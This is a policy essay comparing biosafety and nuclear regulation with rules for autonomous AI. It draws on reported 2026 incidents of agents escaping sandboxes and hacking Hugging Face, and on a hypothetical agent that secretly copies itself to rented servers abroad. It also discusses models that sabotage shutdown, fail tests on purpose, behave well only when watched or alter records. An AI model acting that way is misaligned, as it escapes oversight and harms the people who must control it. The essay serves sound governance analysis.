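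The broader interpretation works best for a model that a company also sells, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the July trouble. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July attack but that future incidents may not be reportable. If this is right, a company could reduce its duties by running its riskiest experiments on unreleased models.

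*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act can apply to a model even if its developer keeps it in-house. A recital in the Act's preamble supports this argument. It exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its products might not meet those conditions. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the articles, so a court would have to decide how far this one applies.

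The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but that doesn't settle whether it covers an AI system's escape. The phrase refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is unplanned and outside that purpose.

Biosafety law avoids much of this dispute because its exemption for contained use depends on how good the containment is, whereas the AI Act's exemption depends on when the testing takes place, even if the sandbox is poor. Amending the Act to use the biosafety test would not burden legitimate research, and it would give developers a reason to check that their sandboxes are isolated. Until then, the Commission's position is a reasonable reading of an unclear text, but a company facing a large fine would have a serious argument against it.

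### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people.

By the end of August, the European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to 虎嗅网. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, later said the first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

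In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their agents' attacks. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. That month the Act's scientific advisers warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory relies on the broad interpretation of the Act, so a formal case might produce the first ruling on whether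 the Act's duties apply to internal research.

American regulators have turned to older law. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. The commission can investigate without first deciding what counts as a frontier model or when testing ends.

### Who could order a shutdown?

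The US nuclear regulator could keep the Peach Bottom plant closed until its owner improved. The AI Act gives the AI Office a milder version of this power. The office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting market access is among the Act's strongest tools, but that it is limited because a provider can reply that it has already shut the model down and moved on to another. OpenAI could have given a similar reply within days of discovering the July attack.

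In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to have the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

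The "kill switch" power in a proposed US House bill could be used in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). This definition fits misaligned AI much better than hacking law does. It depends on what the model did and what the developer intended, so nobody would have to prove that the developer was reckless.

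Developers would also have to report certain events:

- ten or more deaths;
- $100 million in damage;
- a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down;
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

But they would have to report only those that happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.) The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, yet the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* suggests this is because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face revealed the attack. The sponsors could argue that an agent on a third party's server is no longer in a structured test, but the bill would be better if it said so.

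An emergency stop order would have helped little in July. OpenAI could stop the agents as soon as it understood what they were doing, but it took twelve days to understand, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no better source of information. The power to order a stop would matter more if a developer knew about a danger and refused to act, for example because a shutdown would be expensive. Even then, an order to the developer would not stop a copy running on somebody else's machines.

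Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticise kill-switch proposals for leaving unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The Lieu-Moran bill names the official who decides, but the other two objections are harder to answer because hospitals or banks may come to depend on the model that an official wants to switch off. By contrast, a nuclear regulator can prepare for the loss of one power station because it knows roughly how much electricity the others can supply. The bill had not become law by late October, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

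### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

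A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a closer precedent for the new channel than the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and so start a war. The new channel also connects two rivals that might each mistake the other's accident for an attack. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its servers. If an escaped American agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have similar trouble telling whose it was, and more reason to suspect a government.

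The 1986 convention sets rules on what a warning must contain and who must be reachable to receive it. Neither government has announced comparable terms for the AI channel. The channel also depends on the U.S. government knowing what American companies' systems have done. Under the state laws now in force, an AI developer might discover an attack like the one on Hugging Face and have no duty to tell any American authority.

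## Which features could be carried over to autonomous AI?

Graded containment, early notification and channelled liability could carry over to autonomous AI if governments adapted them. Prior consent could be required before a company trains or releases a model, but it would not work as a border check. Peer review would mainly help developers that already want to be careful. Precaution needs a clear trigger. All six features work better on an AI system that a company still controls than on a copy running on a stranger's computer.

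### What the older rules depend on

The older rules rely on facts about seeds, insects and reactors that their drafters could mostly take for granted. Six conditions matter for AI:

- Officials can recognise the thing they regulate. A laboratory can test a maize kernel for an added gene.
- Someone carries it across the border, with papers that a customs officer can check.
- Experts can assess the danger before release, at least roughly.
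- The law can name an operator, such as the holder of a reactor's licence.
- The hazard does not work against its containment. A mosquito may fly through an open door, but it will not pick a lock.
- Somebody can stop the thing or take it back.

Gene drives already fail two of these conditions, because mosquitoes carrying them cross borders on their own and nobody can recall a drive once it is released. This is largely why governments have found gene drives harder to regulate than genetically modified cotton.

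Governments can sometimes create a missing condition, such as a means of detection. The European Union requires a company that wants to sell a genetically modified food to supply a method for detecting it, and an official reference laboratory checks that the method works. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point to this laboratory as a useful way to think about controls on AI. An AI developer could similarly give a regulator a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, which would help investigators identify a stray copy. However, a simple fingerprint would match only exact copies, so it would not identify a copy after retraining had changed its weights.

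### One agent in three countries

Suppose a firm in country A runs an AI agent that looks after customers' websites. The agent can rent and pay for servers, and it can read the files that hold its own weights because an engineer stored them in the wrong place. In training it learned that tasks fail when a machine goes down. One night, without being told to, it copies itself to a rented server in country B and another in country C, opening the accounts under invented names and paying six months in advance. Each hosting company sees only a new customer who has paid. The firm notices the missing money twelve days later.

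AI models have copied themselves in tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic described no model copying itself in their reports on the break-ins of 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that models could copy themselves across a test network of vulnerable machines, and that a copy could repeat the process. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which the stronger models completed the whole process. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) points out that the Anthropic experiments left out some security steps.

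If the older rules applied unchanged to the agent, their requirements before the copying would have varied widely. Under the Cartagena Protocol, nobody would have needed consent from B or C, since nobody exported anything, but A should have had the agent's risks assessed before its first release. The conditions for gene drives would also have called for a risk assessment. The Convention on Nuclear Safety would have required much more, including a licence, a regulator with enough staff and continued safety assessment for as long as the agent ran. Nuclear liability law would have made the firm buy insurance, while computer-crime law would have required nothing.

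While the copies were running, A's government would have had to warn B and C under the Protocol, and probably also under a rule like the 1986 nuclear convention if the copies could do significant harm abroad. Neither duty could have helped during the twelve days when nobody in A knew about the copies.

Afterwards, people harmed by the copies could claim compensation from the firm without proving fault, as they could after a reactor accident. The firm would also have to repair the damage under a rule like the one in the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol. Prosecutors would have little basis for charges, because no person intended what happened and the agent rented the servers instead of breaking into them.

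All these duties fall on the firm or on A's government. The hosting companies would have none, although only they could simply switch the copies off.

### Prior consent

A consent rule works only if somebody applies for consent. Nobody applied for the agent in A, and officials in B had no shipment to stop at the port. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that AI agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide about each copy. It instead proposes a standing rule that every copy must be registered from the moment it exists and that unregistered copying is forbidden. The Cartagena Protocol works a little like this when an importing country's first decision also settles how it will treat later shipments.

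An agent that copies itself against its developer's wishes may not register the copy. Registration would still help if hosting companies had to check the register and verify their customers' identities. A country could impose that duty on its own companies without other countries' cooperation. An agent might pass itself off as a human customer, but identity checks were among the steps that models failed in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 replication tests.

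Consent is more practical before a model is trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Governments would have leverage because they could refuse advanced chips to companies that did not submit to oversight. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

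This would let A decide without B or C having a say. Sayapin argues that some technologies need collective limits that do not depend on one state's consent. Belfield proposes one such limit, an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

Belfield acknowledges that these plans make much less sense if leading models stop needing enormous computing power. This weakness is especially serious for self-copying AI. Zhou and Freeman worry about models small enough to run on cheap household devices, and expected such models to match the successful ones in their tests by the end of 2026. Requiring approval for large training runs might catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss the small ones that acquire it a year later.

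### Graded containment

AI developers have to test a model to learn how much containment it needs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers generally consider these tests an immature science, because a small change in a question's wording can change the result. The UK institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

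Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Righetti that could help a regulator set containment levels. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Light barriers would therefore be enough for models that cannot copy themselves even under easy conditions, and other models would be kept behind strong barriers until someone showed that these were unnecessary. The argument does not hold if a model fails on purpose, so testers would also have to look for hidden ability, for example by briefly training the model on the task and testing it again.

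The barriers can also fail. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts the OpenAI case with one in which a faulty test set-up gave Anthropic's models internet access. An outside inspector with a checklist would probably have caught the faulty set-up, but a checklist is much less useful against agents like OpenAI's, which attacked the software meant to contain them. Physically disconnecting the test machines would be safer, though it would make some tests slower and less realistic.

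Wilson uses CERN's Large Hadron Collider as an example of why the inspector should come from outside. Scientists at CERN wrote almost all the collider's safety reports, which found no danger. Nine days after the collider started in 2008, an electrical fault that four engineering reviews had missed shut it down for 14 months. The accident was unrelated to the catastrophe that critics feared, but it weakened the case for trusting the builders' own assurances. Wilson would make independent assessment compulsory for technologies that could cause a global disaster.

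Laboratory containment would not have stopped the agent in A, because it was already at work and needed the internet to do its job. The equivalent for such an agent is a limit on what it can access. The firm could have capped its spending, let only people open accounts, and kept the weights where the agent could not read them. A misaligned agent is in much the same position as an insider, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, the level that would probably stop an insider or a criminal gang.

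*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) suggests training models to refuse instructions to copy themselves. That would make misuse harder, but nobody told the agent in A to copy itself.

### Early notification

Radiation revealed the Chernobyl accident, but an escaped copy of an AI system gives off no comparable signal, so a warning depends on someone finding the copy and understanding what it is.

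Delay does more harm when the hazard multiplies. Zhou and Freeman expect that the number of copies on household devices might double over a period of days. If the two copies in B and C doubled in number every three days, there would be 2 × 2⁴ = 32 when the firm noticed on day twelve. There would be about 100 by day seventeen, the end of the five days that the EU's code of practice allows for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

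Defenders would then have to remove copies faster than new ones appeared. If the number of copies doubled every three days and defenders removed a share r of them in each period, the number would change by a factor of 2(1 − r), so it would fall only if r were more than half. If they removed 60% each period, clearing 100 copies would take about two months. These figures assume that defenders can find the copies and that vulnerable devices do not run out, but they show why a deadline that suits a chemical leak may be too long for AI that copies itself.

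A notification rule carried over to AI would need a fixed list of events to report and a duty to search for escapes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* includes, among the nuclear precedents it covers, a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable. The appearance of a model's weights on an outsider's server is a good candidate, because nobody has to judge how dangerous it is before reporting it. Hosting companies should have to report it too, since the firm in A could learn about the missing money only from its accounts, while the company in B could see the server running.

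*Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes that registered agents report any unregistered agent they encounter. These reports might be useful, but they should not be the main way to detect unregistered agents, because agents may help one another instead, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Review by peers

If AI reviews took place every three years, like the nuclear ones, their reports would describe systems that had already been retired. More frequent reviews are feasible because, by Belfield's estimate, international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies.

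Trust may be harder to establish. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that cooperation on complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI reviewers could require less trust by examining sandboxes and incident records but not training methods. OpenAI let outside researchers examine its agents' records after the Hugging Face attack, so at least one company has been willing to accept that much scrutiny after an incident.

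Visits like those of the nuclear industry's own association are a better model than the governments' exchange of reports. A reviewer who visited the firm in country A might have asked why the agent could read its own weights, while one reading A's national report in Vienna would probably never have heard of the firm.

The firm could still ignore the advice. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause the development of a model. The power to pause development would provide a penalty that the nuclear reviews lack, but governments would have to let an outside body have authority over their AI companies, and they have refused to allow this for their reactors.

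### Strict liability on one operator

Nuclear law can direct every claim to one operator because every reactor has one. For the agent, the obvious party to hold liable is the firm in A. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the acts of escaped copies to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even though nobody there oversees them any longer. A statute could expressly make that organisation liable, and *Law at the Speed of AI* would let the rules for an agent specify in advance who is responsible for its unregistered copies.

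Someone would still have to connect the copy with the firm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this the problem of "thin" identity, the link between an AI system's action and a responsible human. In their example, a householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent launches 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan. They compare the remedy to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

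Company law could make the search harder. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a warning about an AI-run legal entity with copies in three jurisdictions, where a court could revoke the charter of one and seize the assets of another without affecting the third. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a study by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre that develops the same idea with a scenario in which thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands shift assets among themselves whenever a regulator pursues one. Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, but they have not worked out how to stop people from being paid to pose as that human.

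Arbel and colleagues propose almost the opposite, an "algorithmic corporation" with human owners and AI managers that could hold property and be sued. AI systems that needed the corporation's money and computing power would have a reason to obey the law, because a court could take those resources away. This might work for agents that do business openly, but it would have little effect on the copies in B and C, which have six months of paid server time and no property that a court could find.

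Channelling all liability to the firm would also protect a hosting company that ignored a clear warning. The firm should pay the victims first, so that they have to sue only one defendant, but the law should let the firm recover money from a host that kept a copy running after learning what it was.

### Precaution

Precaution depends least on the particular technology, because it is a rule for making decisions before the facts are known. Wilson distinguishes three forms. Under the UN climate convention, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. World Trade Organization law permits some trade restrictions when the evidence is insufficient. The convention on trade in endangered species requires governments, when in doubt, to act in the best interest of the species. Wilson prefers this third, affirmative form for technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

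An affirmative rule for AI has to specify which steps it covers, or it would stop everything. The best test is whether people could undo the step, which they often can when a company hosts the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A similar order could not retrieve weights that thousands of people had already downloaded, or switch off the copy in C.

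A developer might therefore have to show that a model cannot copy itself unaided before publishing its weights. Under the same rule, the firm in A would have had to show this before giving its agent a means of payment. Who bears the burden of proof matters because the tests are immature. If officials had to prove the danger, the model would usually be released before they could.

Afina and Lewis argued in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that moving too fast to control it could also do harm. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI systems can get past their developers' controls, though none caused a catastrophe. A rule that covered only irreversible steps would address much of the concern about haste, because it would not apply to most uses of AI. In *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Llerena (2023) similarly favours tiers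 of risk to avoid intruding on minor applications.

| Feature | What would have to be true of AI | Is it true now? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Someone applies before the system spreads | For large training runs and planned releases, but not for an agent that copies itself | Approval before training or release; checks by hosting companies |
| Graded containment | Tests reveal dangerous abilities, and the system cannot defeat its barriers | Partly | Outside inspectors; disconnected test machines; weights that the agent cannot read |
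| Early notification | Someone quickly finds an escaped copy and recognises it | Often not | A duty to search; a fixed list of events; reports from hosting companies |
| Review by peers | Developers let reviewers see their weaknesses | Occasionally | Frequent visits that focus on containment; power to pause development |
| Strict liability on one operator | Investigators can trace a copy to a party able to pay | Usually for hosted models, rarely for altered downloads | A named party for escaped copies; fingerprints of weights; insurance |
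| Precaution | Officials can identify the steps that people cannot undo | Yes for publishing weights, less clearly for other steps | Proof of safety from the developer before those steps |

### Treaties and the nuclear comparison

In the early 2010s, Wilson found the Cartagena Protocol a poor defence against a global disaster. Wilson argued that it mostly regulates movements across borders, while the dangerous work happens in a laboratory in one country, and that it lets each government decide which risks are acceptable. Wilson's proposed treaty would add an expert body, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publications.

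Wilson argued that treaty membership would have to be worldwide because risky work moves to wherever it is legal. An American physicist who wanted to clone a human threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. The agent in A had no such plan and still reached a country without rules, so the argument is stronger for self-copying AI. The case for covering AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology in one treaty is weaker. Wilson expected the three technologies to merge, but officials would control advanced AI through chips and data centres, which would not help them control an engineered virus.

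Most later proposals look to nuclear law. Afina and Lewis reject that model because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can search for special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is software. They prefer staged releases with audits, as for new medicines, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Belfield finds the nuclear comparison attractive, also on physical grounds, because advanced chips are scarce and large data centres are visible.

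Both positions are reasonable because they concern different stages. Inspectors could probably find a data centre that was training one of the world's most powerful models. But a copy running on a rented server looks like any other customer, so what happened in B and C supports Afina and Lewis.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works and concluded that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are not very similar. It can supply concepts, help people avoid methods that failed, and make ambitious plans easier to discuss. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one of those works, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

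Belfield's chip agreement could meet the same suspicion, since it would build on existing export controls. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the World Internet Conference in China, argues that technology controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. The report would instead put the United Nations at the centre. China would not join a treaty it saw as a way to keep it behind, and it is one of the two countries whose membership matters most.

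Other proposals limit the computing power used in training. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds for oversight between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations, so the strictest is 10,000 times lower than the most lenient. Some plans add a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory, or nobody, could build models. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would have governments prohibit artificial superintelligence. A small model that had learned to copy itself might fall outside all these rules.

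Researchers have started to work out how limits on AI research could be enforced. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how such an agreement might end, and names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty was to last 15 years and could be extended by five. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. An exit clause makes it easier for a hesitant government to join, but it is poorly suited to self-copying systems because they would still be running after the government had left.

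The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that prohibition is the right first response. Its essay on the Hugging Face break-in borrows the term "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems fail in unexpected ways even when managed flawlessly. The essay recommends learning from small accidents and building the capacity to respond, as computer scientists did after the Morris worm. The emergency team founded in 1988 began with four part-time workers, and a wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to develop, mostly because people in different countries had to learn to trust one another.

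B and C would need a team like that, but the essay is less convincing as a case against stricter rules. It acknowledges Perrow's point that society might redesign or abandon technologies whose accidents it could not prevent. Learning from an accident also works best once the accident is over, as the Morris worm was within days.

### Could a capable system get around the rules?

Organisms evolve and reactors break down, but neither makes plans, as a capable AI system might. It might find out that a country has no register and go there first, behave well only when tested, or alter the records that investigators would need. If so, rules borrowed from biosafety could give governments too much confidence.

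*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* sets out an extreme version of this objection, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which misalignment stays hidden until people have lost control and nobody gets a second attempt. Early notification would be useless because there would be no warning to pass on. But the case for a treaty against superintelligence also requires that a treaty be the best remedy and that governments need it now, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for those two claims far less fully.

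Current AI systems do not hide their activity very well. OpenAI's agents left several signs before they reached Hugging Face, but people failed to act on them. This supports investing in monitoring now, although a more capable system might leave fewer signs.

Inspectors have dealt with deliberate evasion before. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's weapons inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. But those inspectors were looking for nuclear materials, which no government could make undetectable by rewriting a file, so their experience is more useful for checking data centres than for finding copies of an AI.

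The objection is strongest against rules that depend on how the system behaves in a test or on people noticing an escape. It is much weaker against precautions in place before the agent starts. An agent cannot spend money it has no access to, or copy weights it cannot read, unless it first defeats those controls or persuades a person to lift them. Liability falls somewhere in between, because it may not deter the agent at all but gives the firm a reason to limit what the agent can access.

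The objection is much harder to answer once copies are running in several places. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found in an isolated test network that an AI-driven worm was resilient because it had no single point of failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly concludes that no one has the legal authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere at once. In the hypothetical, A can order the firm to stop its agent, but it needs B and C to deal with the copies.
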